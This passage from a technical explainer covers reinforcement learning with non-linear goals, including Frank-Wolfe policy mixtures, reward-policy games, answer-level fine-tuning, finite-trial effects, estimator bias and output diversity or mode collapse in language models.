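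### Building a mixture of policies

Frank-Wolfe methods use the same rewards but take much larger steps. In each round, the program computes the first variation at the current policy and trains a new policy to convergence with that as the reward. It then adds the new policy to a mixture with the earlier ones and recomputes the first variation at the mixture. Since the reward stays fixed within a round, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the new policy.

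Suppose we run this on the goal from the table, starting from the same policy and giving every policy in the mixture equal weight. B has the highest recomputed reward at the start, so the second policy always answers B. The mixture is now 40% A, 55% B and 5% C, and its score of 1.37 is close to the optimum. But C has become so rare that its reward is 1.50, compared with 1.46 for A and 1.30 for B. The third policy therefore always answers C, which is gibberish, and the score drops to 1.18. After that, the new policies alternate between always answering A and always answering B. Once there are 17 policies, the mixture gives A 46% of the time, B 48% and C 6%.

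So the mixture gets close to the optimum even though almost every policy in it is bad. A developer who kept only the newest policy would have a model that always gives the same name. To use the mixture, a program has to pick one of its policies at random for each request, or for each episode in a task with many steps. For language models, this means storing many sets of weights, whereas non-linear GRPO produces only one.

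The drop in the third round came from giving the new policy a third of the weight. A variant called fully corrective Frank-Wolfe, which chooses all the weights again in each round, would have given the gibberish policy a small share. Zahavy and colleagues note that variants of this kind can converge geometrically when there are finitely many states and actions.

They also point out that an early method for imitating an expert, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, is essentially Frank-Wolfe. It tries to minimize the squared distance between the expert's state visit frequencies and the learner's. In each round, the reward for a state is recomputed as the expert's visit frequency minus the learner's. If the learner's policies have gone through a doorway less often than the expert did, going through it earns a positive reward in the next round.

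### A game between a policy and a reward

We can also describe the changing reward as the move of an opponent. A straight line that touches a concave curve at one point lies on or above it everywhere else. The curve's height at any point is therefore the lowest height of all its tangents there. For a concave goal, each tangent is an expected reward plus a constant, which gives

$$F(\pi)=\min_u\Big\{\sum_y\pi(y)\,u(y)+c(u)\Big\},\qquad c(u)=\max_q\Big\{F(q)-\sum_y q(y)\,u(y)\Big\}.$$

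This relation is known as Fenchel duality. For entropy, $c(u)=\log\sum_y e^{-u(y)}$, and the minimum is at $u(y)=-\log\pi(y)$, which is the first variation again.

Maximizing $F$ is now a two-player game. One player chooses a policy to make the total in the braces high, and the other chooses a reward function $u$ to make it low. If the policy player always answers A, the reward player can lower the reward for A. Lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't help the reward player, because $c(u)$ rises by that amount. When $u$ is fixed, the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

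Zahavy and colleagues study a version of this game that is repeated over many rounds, with the occupancy measure in place of the output distribution. In each round, the reward player sets rewards based on the earlier policies, and the policy player responds. A player's average regret is how much worse it did per round than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. They show that the average of all the policies falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. For standard algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Frank-Wolfe is the case in which the reward player uses the first variation at the average of the past policies and the policy player finds the best response.

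The policy player can also make a single update per round instead of training to the end. Zahavy and colleagues prove that this works for UCRL2, a standard algorithm for exploring an unknown environment. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, it needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, while their bound for nearly complete retraining in each round grows as $1/\epsilon^3$. Both figures assume that the reward player achieves low regret, and they leave out the samples needed to estimate how often the policies visit each state.

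The title of their paper, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, refers to a reward that changes from round to round. It is therefore consistent with the proofs, including a lemma in the same paper, that no fixed reward can express some of these goals. Even the reward player's best final choice is not enough by itself. In the last row of the table, all three rewards are 1.38, so every policy is optimal.

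Someone also has to write down $F$ before the reward player can compute anything. The result therefore does not support the reward hypothesis, which is a claim about what people can express with a reward. It mainly helps engineers, who can reuse their existing reinforcement learning software.

### Goals about final answers

A reasoning model may write several pages before it gives its final answer, and often only the answer matters. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) applies the game to goals about the distribution of final answers. Computing this distribution directly is infeasible, because the probability of an answer such as 77 is a sum over every piece of reasoning that ends in 77.

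Here $y$ is the whole text, $E(y)$ is its final answer, and $\nu_\pi$ is the distribution of final answers under $\pi$. The objective is a concave goal $F(\nu_\pi)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from a reference model $\pi_0$. The opponent chooses a probability distribution $q$ over final answers. Mohri and colleagues call $q$ the target. The reward for a text is $\beta\log q(E(y))$. Any list of rewards for final answers can be written in this form, up to an added constant, for some $q$.

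Their first theorem has two parts. The game has the same value as the original problem, and the best policy against a fixed target is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,q(E(y)).$$

Suppose the reference model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. It reaches the right answer, 77, by one route 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time. The other 60% of the time it leaves out 19 and answers 58. If the target puts 90% on 77 and 10% on 58, the best policy takes these three routes 64%, 21% and 14% of the time. The first correct route is still three times as likely as the second, because the target changes how often the model gives each answer but not the relative likelihood of different routes to the same answer.

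In practice, the program draws a group of texts, estimates the target $q$ from their final answers, and makes one GRPO update with $\log q$ as the reward. The target depends on the goal. For an ordinary expected reward, the target is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ and never changes. When the goal is entropy, the target favors rare final answers, which justifies an earlier rule of thumb.

In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues state that the players can also take turns making their exact best responses, and that this converges to the optimum. For entropy, the claim fails when the entropy weight is $\beta$ or more. For example, with two possible final answers, an entropy weight of $\beta$ and a reference model that splits 80–20, the best target against a policy is proportional to $1/\nu_\pi$, so the best response to that target is proportional to $\pi_0/\nu_\pi$. Starting from the reference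 model, the policy alternates forever between 50–50 and 80–20, while the optimum is two thirds to one third. With a larger weight, the swings grow. Taking small enough steps instead of exact best responses avoids the problem.

In the experiments with language models, the goal is agreement instead of variety. A model that understands a question should give the same answer when someone rephrases it, so the program samples responses to a question and to a paraphrase of it and pools them. Two methods reward these responses without using the correct answers. Coherence-GRPO gives a reward of 1 to each response whose final answer is the most common one in the pool. Pairwise-GRPO rewards each response for its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

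Mohri and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on school math problems (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A TriviaQA answer counts as correct if it exactly matches a reference answer.

| Model and test | Before training | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
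| Llama 3.2, GSM8K | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.2, TriviaQA | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Phi-3, TriviaQA | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |

These are real gains for training without an answer key, although Llama's confidence intervals on GSM8K before and after Coherence-GRPO overlap. Coherence-GRPO's weak results on TriviaQA may arise because it requires answers to be identical, while trivia answers can mean the same thing in different words.

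The results are weaker evidence for the game itself. They compare the trained models only with the same models before training, so they can't show whether the game adds anything to other ways of rewarding agreement. The majority vote is also only a crude approximation of the theory's target, which is a geometric mean of the answer distributions for the different wordings. And rewarding agreement reinforces a popular answer just as readily when it is wrong.

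A separate test in an artificial environment has a baseline, but that baseline is an older method that subtracts a running average over all tasks, not ordinary GRPO. In this environment, 10,000 possible texts lead to 10 answers, and the base reward jumps between 0 and 8 while a correct answer adds only 1. The game version of GRPO reaches 100% accuracy, and the older method stalls at about 80%. The game version does better because it subtracts the group's own average, which ordinary GRPO also does.

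### Unknown environments and image models

A language model can compute the probability of any text it writes, but a program moving through a maze or a warehouse has to estimate how often its current policy visits each place before it can compute the first variation. There may be too many places to count the visits to each one.

Lin and colleagues solve this for environments in which the chance of each next state depends on a short list of known features and one unknown matrix. Visit frequencies then depend on the average values of the features, so the program has only a modest number of quantities to estimate. It recomputes the reward from these estimates, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and updates the policy multiplicatively, as in the A/B/C example, with estimates of long-run reward in the exponent.

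If the program collects fresh data for every update, the number of runs it needs to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many. A second version reuses data from earlier policies and needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ runs, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Both rates match those known for ordinary expected reward in similar settings, so the changing reward does not worsen them. As with Frank-Wolfe, the guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies from training.

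Image generators can't use the entropy reward $-\log\pi(y)$, because the probability of a finished image is intractable. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses goals based on distances between images. In the main version, the goal is the expected reward minus a penalty for the distance between the model's distribution of images and that of the original model. The first variation of the penalty adds to each image's score its average distance from the current model's other images, minus its average distance from the original model's images. This favors varied images that stay close to what the original model would make.

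Three such penalties were tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one task, the model had to draw the right objects in the right arrangement. Training for this task makes the images for a given prompt more alike. A stronger KL-type penalty reduces this effect, but if it is too strong, the model no longer reaches the highest scores. At a task score of 0.96, the best model with only the KL-type penalty had a diversity of 0.174, while the models with a recomputed reward had 0.193 to 0.225, up to 29% higher. This was still well below the original model's diversity of 0.302. With the recomputed reward, each training step took 3–9% longer.

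This is better evidence for the method than the experiments on agreement, because Passaro and colleagues compare models at equal task scores, train each one three times, and also tune the baseline's penalty. The 29% gain comes from the version that directly rewards dissimilarity as measured by a network called DreamSim. They also use DreamSim, though a different branch of it, to measure diversity. The main version, which uses no such network, gains about 13%. All the experiments are on images.

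### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence theorem for non-linear GRPO concerns probability distributions, but real training adjusts a network's weights, which may be unable to produce the required change in the distribution. Takakura and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for imperfect updates. If the average squared error from these updates is at most $\delta$, the shortfall can include an extra $2\delta/\beta$. With a $\beta$ of 0.0001, this extra term is $20{,}000\delta$. The theorem does not provide a way to determine $\delta$ for a given network.

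Fatkhullin and colleagues study when adjusting the parameters directly still leads to the global optimum. They require every change in the parameters to change the underlying variable, here the distribution, by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. In one of their examples, the task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $2\pi$. With $u=\cos(x/2)$, the objective becomes $2u^2-1$, which is convex in $u$. Gradient descent that starts at $x=0$ stays there, at the maximum, because the slope in $x$ is zero. If we exclude a small interval at each end, the condition holds and gradient descent finds the minimum. Convergence may still be very slow. They cite a function with a single minimum and a hidden convex form for which the number of steps needed to reduce the objective by 75% grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

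Neural networks don't meet the condition, because very different weights can produce the same policy. They also have flat regions like the one at $x=0$. When a model gives one of two answers 99.9% of the time, a small change in the scores that determine the probabilities shifts those probabilities about 250 times less than it would if both answers were equally likely. So a model that has nearly collapsed onto one answer recovers slowly, whatever the reward.

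Some goals have no useful first variation. For example, if the goal is to answer A at least half the time, a small change in the probabilities almost never changes whether the policy meets it. When it doesn't, the recomputed rewards are all zero and training does not change the policy.

With convex goals, the recomputed rewards exist, but training on them can end at a policy that isn't the best one. Suppose two people ask the same question and should get the same answer. The goal is 1 if both get A, 0.5 if both get B, which is a worse answer, and 0 if their answers differ. The average score is $\pi(A)^2+0.5\,\pi(B)^2$, which is convex. The recomputed rewards are $2\pi(A)$ for A and $\pi(B)$ for B. A policy that starts with 20% A and 80% B earns 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, so training moves it toward always answering B, which scores 0.5. Always answering A would score 1, but training reaches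 that policy only if A starts with more than a third of the probability.

Zahavy and colleagues note that a well-known robotics method for learning varied skills maximizes a convex function of the visits. Their guarantee therefore does not cover it, even though its rewards have the same form as those in their game.

In the example of two people with one question, a fixed reward does better than a recomputed one. A convex goal always reaches its maximum at some policy that gives a single answer, so we can score each answer by the goal's value when the policy always gives that answer. The scores are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Ordinary training on these scores produces a policy that always answers A, even if it starts out answering A 20% of the time.

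## What changes when only a few answers are sampled

The fixed scores in that example, 1 for A and 0.5 for B, are the goal's values when a program draws one answer and treats it as the whole output distribution. A policy that answers A 20% of the time averages 0.6 over such single draws, but the goal's value for its true output distribution is 0.36.

Every goal $F$ has these two versions. One applies $F$ to the policy's true probabilities. The other draws a batch of $n$ answers, applies $F$ to the frequencies in the batch, and averages the result over many batches:

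$$F(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F_n(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat\pi_n)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi_n(y)$ is the share of the $n$ answers that equal $y$. For expected reward, the two always agree. For entropy, they don't. An even split between A and B has entropy 0.69, but half of all batches of two answers repeat a name and have entropy 0, so the average is 0.35. With eight answers the average is 0.63, and with one answer it is 0 for every policy.

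The direction of the gap follows from Jensen's inequality. Batch frequencies average to the policy's probabilities. If the goal is concave, its value at that average is at least the average of its values on the batches, so $F_n(\pi)\le F(\pi)$. If the goal is convex, the inequality is reversed.

### Training for many runs, deploying for one

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study this gap for agents that take many steps. A trial is one complete run of the task, and the goal depends on how often the agent visits each state. The infinite-trials objective applies the goal to the expected visit frequencies, as most research on concave goals does. The finite-trials objective applies the goal to the frequencies observed across $n$ runs, then takes the expectation. One of their examples is a trading strategy, which a developer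 can test on thousands of simulated markets but run only once on the real one.

Suppose the developer optimizes the infinite-trials objective and then deploys the policy for $n$ runs. Mutti and colleagues bound the loss compared with the best policy for $n$ runs. They assume that $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the total change in the frequencies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

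where $T$ is the number of steps and $S$ the number of states. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound, but it starts out very large. With three states, six steps and $\delta=0.05$, it takes about 5,300 runs to fall below $2L$, which the loss can't exceed anyway. Entropy doesn't even satisfy the assumption, because its slope is infinite where a frequency is zero. The evidence that single runs suffer comes from the experiments instead.

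Mutti and colleagues compare the best infinite-trials policy with the best single-trial policy in three tiny environments, over 1,000 runs. In an exploration task with three states and six steps, the single-trial policy visits every state equally often in every run. The infinite-trials policy randomizes in all three states, so it visits them unevenly in some runs. In an investment task, the goal is to maximize the average over the worst 40% of outcomes, and the single-trial policy does significantly better because it reacts to what has happened so far. In an imitation task, the expert spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-trial policy reproduces these proportions in every run, while the infinite-trials policy sometimes misses them. The environments were made as simple as possible, so the results show that using the infinite-trials policy for a single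 trial can hurt performance, but not by how much in practical tasks.

The difference can persist even when a task never ends, although they suggested that it fades. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) gives a counterexample in which an agent moves to one of two states at the start and stays there forever. The goal is to keep the sum of the squared visit frequencies low. Ignoring the first step, every run scores 1, however long it lasts. If the agent is equally likely to choose either state, its expected visit frequencies score 0.5, while frequencies averaged over $K$ runs have an expected score of $0.5+1/(2K)$. For strongly curved goals like this one, Santos and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks no faster than $1/K$, unless every run has the same visit frequencies.

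### Why memory helps

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, imagine an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it stands in the middle, its average visits are even, but half of its runs explore the same room twice. An agent that remembers where it has been can explore both rooms every time. (A clock would also do here, because the agent returns to the middle at a known step. It wouldn't be enough if chance events decided which room the agent had entered.)

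If we treat the whole history so far as the state and give the agent a single reward at the end of the run, equal to $F$ of its visit frequencies, we get a larger problem with an ordinary reward. Such a problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, so some deterministic policy with memory is optimal for a single run. If every optimal memoryless policy has to randomize at some point, then memoryless policies do strictly worse than policies with memory from that point on.

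The larger problem is hard to solve. With 10 states and 20 steps, there can be $10^{20}$ complete histories. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on every instance unless P equals NP. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) avoid computing a complete policy in advance. Their agent plans during the run with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and explores the promising ones further. It outperforms the baselines they tested.

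Memory helps across several runs only if each run can take account of the others. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) shows that runs in sequence, or parallel runs that communicate, are equivalent to one longer run, so a deterministic policy with memory is again optimal. Parallel runs that don't communicate, such as separate chats with a language model or the answers in a GRPO group, generally require randomness. For two separate answers, choosing A or B with equal probability still gives the highest average batch entropy.

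### Which version a developer wants

Suppose a million couples each ask a model for a baby name twice, and the model chooses between two names. The provider could toss one coin per couple and give that couple the same name both times. It could also toss a coin for each answer, or let the model see its first answer and give the other name second.

| How the provider chooses names | Entropy over all answers | Average entropy of a couple's two answers |
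| --- | --- | --- |
| One coin per couple | 0.69 | 0 |
| A fresh coin per answer | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| The other name second | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The couples have a reason to prefer one of these versions, but someone who worries about a generation of children with the same name does not. I think the developer should choose the version by asking who experiences the lack of variety and how many answers that person or group sees. A whole population sees so many answers that the goal should be defined on the true output distribution. One user may see two or ten, and a goal about variety within the batch makes no sense for a user who asks once.

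The distinction also affects deployment. If a program serves a Frank-Wolfe mixture by picking one of its policies for each user instead of for each request, answers still vary as much across the population, but an individual user may see no variety.

### Scoring a whole batch

A developer who wants variety within a batch can give each batch of $n$ answers a fixed score $s$. For independent answers, its average is

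$$G(\pi)=\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\pi(y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n)\,s(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

Like the earlier reward for pairs of names, this is an ordinary expected reward over whole batches. It is a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the probabilities of single answers, because each term is a product of $n$ of them. For example, if the policy gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected entropy of a batch of two answers is $2p(1-p)\log 2$.

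Since $s$ is fixed, the program doesn't have to estimate any of the policy's probabilities. The gradient is

$$\nabla G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[s(y_1,\dots,y_n)\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\Big],$$

so a single batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is right on average.

One score again covers several answers, so it doesn't separate their contributions. Suppose a policy answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, and a pair scores 1 if its names differ. When A and B come up together, both earn 1, even though B is the name the policy should give more often. Averaged over many pairs, B earns 0.9 and A earns 0.1, which are half their first variations of 1.8 and 0.2. But A's score varies a lot from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the program instead draws eight answers and scores each by the share of the other seven that differ from it, the averages stay the same and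 A's standard deviation falls to 0.11. Eight answers can be reused this way because the score needs only two at a time, but they would be too few for a score that needs ten at once.

Averaging a score over pairs of sampled answers can exactly express any goal that is quadratic in the answer probabilities, such as a low probability that two answers match. For batches of any fixed size, the average of a fixed score is a polynomial in those probabilities, so it can't equal entropy, which isn't a polynomial.

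### Frequencies in place of probabilities

A model can compute $-\log\pi(y)$ exactly for a whole text, so the entropy of texts doesn't require a score computed from the batch. Goals about final answers are harder because many texts end in the same answer, so the program estimates each answer's probability from the samples. If 2 of 16 sampled solutions end in 77, the program takes 2/16 as the probability of 77 and puts that frequency into a logarithm or a reciprocal.

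Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, analyze the resulting bias in the alignment game, where the reward is the logarithm of a target probability. Let $q$ be an answer's probability and $X$ its count among $K$ independent samples. The frequency $X/K$ is right on average, but its logarithm is too low, again by Jensen's inequality:

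$$\mathbb{E}\log\frac{X}{K}\;\approx\;\log q-\frac{1-q}{2Kq}.$$

With 16 samples, the error is about 0.03 for an answer with probability 50% and 0.28 for one with probability 10%. The approximation becomes inaccurate for much rarer answers, and the logarithm is infinite if an answer is never sampled.

One remedy is to change the goal and its penalty so that the reward is a polynomial in $q$. An exactly unbiased estimate of $q^m$ then exists whenever $m\le K$:

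$$\binom{X}{m}\bigg/\binom{K}{m}.$$

Here $\binom{X}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ of the $X$ samples that give the answer. For $m=2$, the estimate is the share of sample pairs in which both give the answer. Two independent samples both give it with probability $q^2$. A goal that penalizes matching answers needs only $m=1$, with an estimated reward of $1-X/K$.

A developer who wants to keep the logarithm can't remove the bias completely, because the average of any estimate based on $X$ is a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $K$, and a logarithm is not a polynomial. Mohri and colleagues therefore compute a table with one reward for each possible count from 0 to $K$. They choose the entries to minimize the worst bias, weighted by $q$ because a rare answer contributes to few updates. This worst bias shrinks as $1/K^2$, and they prove that no estimate based on the count can do better.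 Adding back the missing $(1-q)/(2Kq)$, with $X/K$ in place of $q$, fails for answers with a probability near $1/K$. Another version of the table has slightly more bias but less variance. The program computes the table once, before training, so using it adds almost no computation.

The work is theoretical, with no experiments, and its analysis doesn't quite match its own training procedure. The procedure rewards only answers it has sampled, and each of these counts toward its own frequency, so $X$ is never zero. For an answer with probability 10% and a group of 16, the average logarithm is then −1.97, which is higher than the true value of −2.30, while the formula above gives about −2.58. The claim that the logarithm gives rare answers too low a reward is therefore wrong for this procedure. The estimate of $q^2$ is also too high, averaging 0.021 instead of 0.01. Counting only the other $K-1$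 answers corrects the polynomial estimates, and the table needs the same change. Even then, GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can bias the update again.

Reciprocals appear in goals that reward rare answers. When a sampled answer counts toward its own frequency, the average of $K/X$ is

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^K}{q},$$

which is the correct value, $1/q$, times the probability that the answer appears in the group at all. An answer with probability 1% should earn 100. In groups of eight it earns 7.7 on average, so this method gives the rarest answers much less encouragement than the goal calls for.

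### How many answers a group needs

Best-of-$N$ goals, which judge a policy by the best of $N$ answers, are easier to estimate. They depend only on the distribution of scores, so the program doesn't need the probability of each separate answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, Takakura and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the first variation estimated from $M$ samples is at most

$$\frac{N^2(N-1)^2}{M},$$

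however many answers are possible. (They measure the error by half the difference between its largest and smallest values, because a constant shift has no effect.)

The bound has a good rate but a large constant. For the best of four answers and a group of eight, it is 18, although the squared error can never exceed 4. The convergence theorem multiplies this error by $2/\beta$, as it does the error from imperfect updates. With a $\beta$ of 0.0001, guaranteeing an extra shortfall of at most 0.01 would take about 290 million samples per prompt.

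Actual errors are much smaller. Takakura and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations per setting with uniformly distributed rewards, for which they could calculate the exact answer. The bias fell quickly as the group size $M$ grew, and nearly vanished once $M$ reached $N$. This fits the theory, since the best-of-$N$ value is a polynomial of degree $N$ and an exactly unbiased estimate generally needs at least $N$ samples. Estimates from smaller groups were still reasonably accurate.

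Rare kinds of answer remain a problem for any estimator. A kind with probability 1% appears in only $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%, of groups of eight. The other 92% contain no example of it to reward, even if the goal is to preserve it. If its probability falls to 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups, and training has even fewer chances to raise it again.

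## Diversity among answers of similar quality

To preserve rare kinds of answer, a training program needs a rule for which answers belong to the same kind. "Time is a river" and "time flows like a river" are different texts, but anyone who asked for several metaphors about time would count them as one idea. Researchers use "diversity" for at least four goals that treat such cases differently.

- Entropy over texts treats every distinct text as a separate answer.
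- Entropy over kinds first sorts the texts, for example by what they compare time to, and adds up the probability of each kind.
- Coverage is the expected number of different good kinds among a given number of answers.
- Reward-proportional sampling means that an answer with twice the reward should come up twice as often.

The table shows the scores of four policies on three of these goals. Each policy produces each of its texts with equal probability, and all gibberish counts as one kind.

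| What the policy writes | Entropy over texts | Entropy over kinds | Good kinds in ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The river metaphor in 1,000 wordings | 6.91 | 0 | 1 |
| A river and a thief, with one wording each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 strings of gibberish | 6.91 | 0 | 0 |
| The same list of ten metaphors every time | 0 | 0, or 2.30 if each item counts | 1, or 10 if each item counts |

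Entropy over texts is a poor goal here because paraphrases and gibberish both get the top score. Entropy over kinds of answers doesn't reward paraphrasing, but it still rewards mixing gibberish with good answers, so it must be combined with a reward for quality. Coverage counts only good kinds, but it depends on how many answers are drawn. If a policy gives one good kind of answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, ten answers cover 1.10 kinds on average, while a thousand almost always cover both.

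Reward-proportional sampling is sensitive to how many bad answers exist. Suppose two good metaphors have a reward of 1 each and a million strings of gibberish have a reward of 0.001 each. The gibberish has a total reward of 1,000, so a policy that samples texts in proportion to reward writes gibberish 99.8% of the time. If we first sort the texts into kinds, with each metaphor as its own kind and all the gibberish as one kind with a reward of 0.001, this falls to 0.05%. The goal also changes when we add a constant to every reward. If answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, C never appears, but if we add 1 to every reward, C appears 20% of the time. Adding a constant doesn't change how expected reward ranks policies.

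The list of ten metaphors is the only case that an ordinary reward can score, because a program can count the good metaphors in a single answer and use the count as a fixed reward. A policy that always writes the same list is then optimal. This suits a user who asks once, but it gives no variety across users.

Answers that list several options also make diversity harder to measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. They report the effective number of kinds, which is the exponential of the entropy and equals 3 for three equally common kinds. It was 6.23 when they counted every item in a list. It was 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, and 85% of those answers compared time to a river.

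### How alike the answers are now

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

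These numbers overstate how much the answers repeat each other, because much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt that use different ideas, such as a river and a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

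Two studies found that models' answers vary less than people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 among one model's answers, 0.750 among different models' answers and 0.657 among people's answers to the same prompts. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids embeddings by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the models' trees, against 31% of people's first answers. Over 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. The comparison is loose because the human data come from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. But the gap is large, and it remains when each model is counted only once.

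Most of the loss in diversity happens before reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows an open model, Olmo 3, through each stage of its training. It measures diversity as the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, over 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

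| Version of Olmo 3 | Training on example answers | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The examples for the Think version came from only two other models, which probably explains its large early drop. Parikh also finds, in three families of open models, that training on examples moves models toward the answers that all models share more than any other training stage does.

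Losing some of the variety was good, because the base model's answers included many different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues considered only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

### Collapse in the best policy itself

Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on one or a few answers when others are about as good. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace it to the objective. Their argument starts from the closed-form best policy under a KL penalty. Dividing its probabilities for two answers gives their odds:

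$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference model gives answers A and B equally often and A's reward is 0.1 higher, then with $\beta=0.01$ the best policy gives A about 22,000 times as often as B. A reward difference that small may be just noise in the reward model.

As we saw earlier, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between answers with equal rewards. If the reference model is nine times as likely to give answer A as answer B, so is the optimal policy. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer earns 1. In such tasks, reinforcement learning does not restore the diversity lost in earlier training stages, because the reference model is usually the model those stages produced.

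When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely. Suppose the reference model makes A 9 times as likely as B, but B's reward is 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, A is still about 3.3 times as likely as B, while with $\beta=0.01$, B is about 2,400 times as likely as A. The two are equally likely only at $\beta\approx0.046$, and another pair of answers would need a different value.

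A common suggestion is to switch the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks call the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, "mode-seeking" because a policy that minimizes it may settle on one peak of a target distribution $p$. They call the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, "mass-covering" because it heavily penalizes a policy that misses part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this distinction matters when the policy is too simple to match the target. A flexible policy can match the target by minimizing either divergence, so its diversity depends on how varied the target is.

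They also work out the best policy when the penalty is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the number $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's odds. With unequal rewards, this policy can also be concentrated, as they argue, but the degree is very different. In the first example, with a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta=0.01$, it gives A 95% of the time and B 5%. Odds of 20 to 1 are lopsided, but a user who asked 50 times would probably see B.

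### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

The odds formula also suggests a repair. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for a good answer and an anchor $z$, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big),$$

and answers below the threshold keep their old one. They call this mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In the 9-to-1 example with equal rewards and $\beta=0.01$, B's reward goes up by only 0.022, and the best policy gives A and B equally often.

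Once we fix the anchor, this is a fixed reward for single answers. It can still single out an even mixture because the full objective includes the KL penalty, which is concave. If $\beta$ is zero, the bonus disappears, and the ties are back. (In practice, the program picks the anchor from each batch of samples, so the reward does shift a little.)

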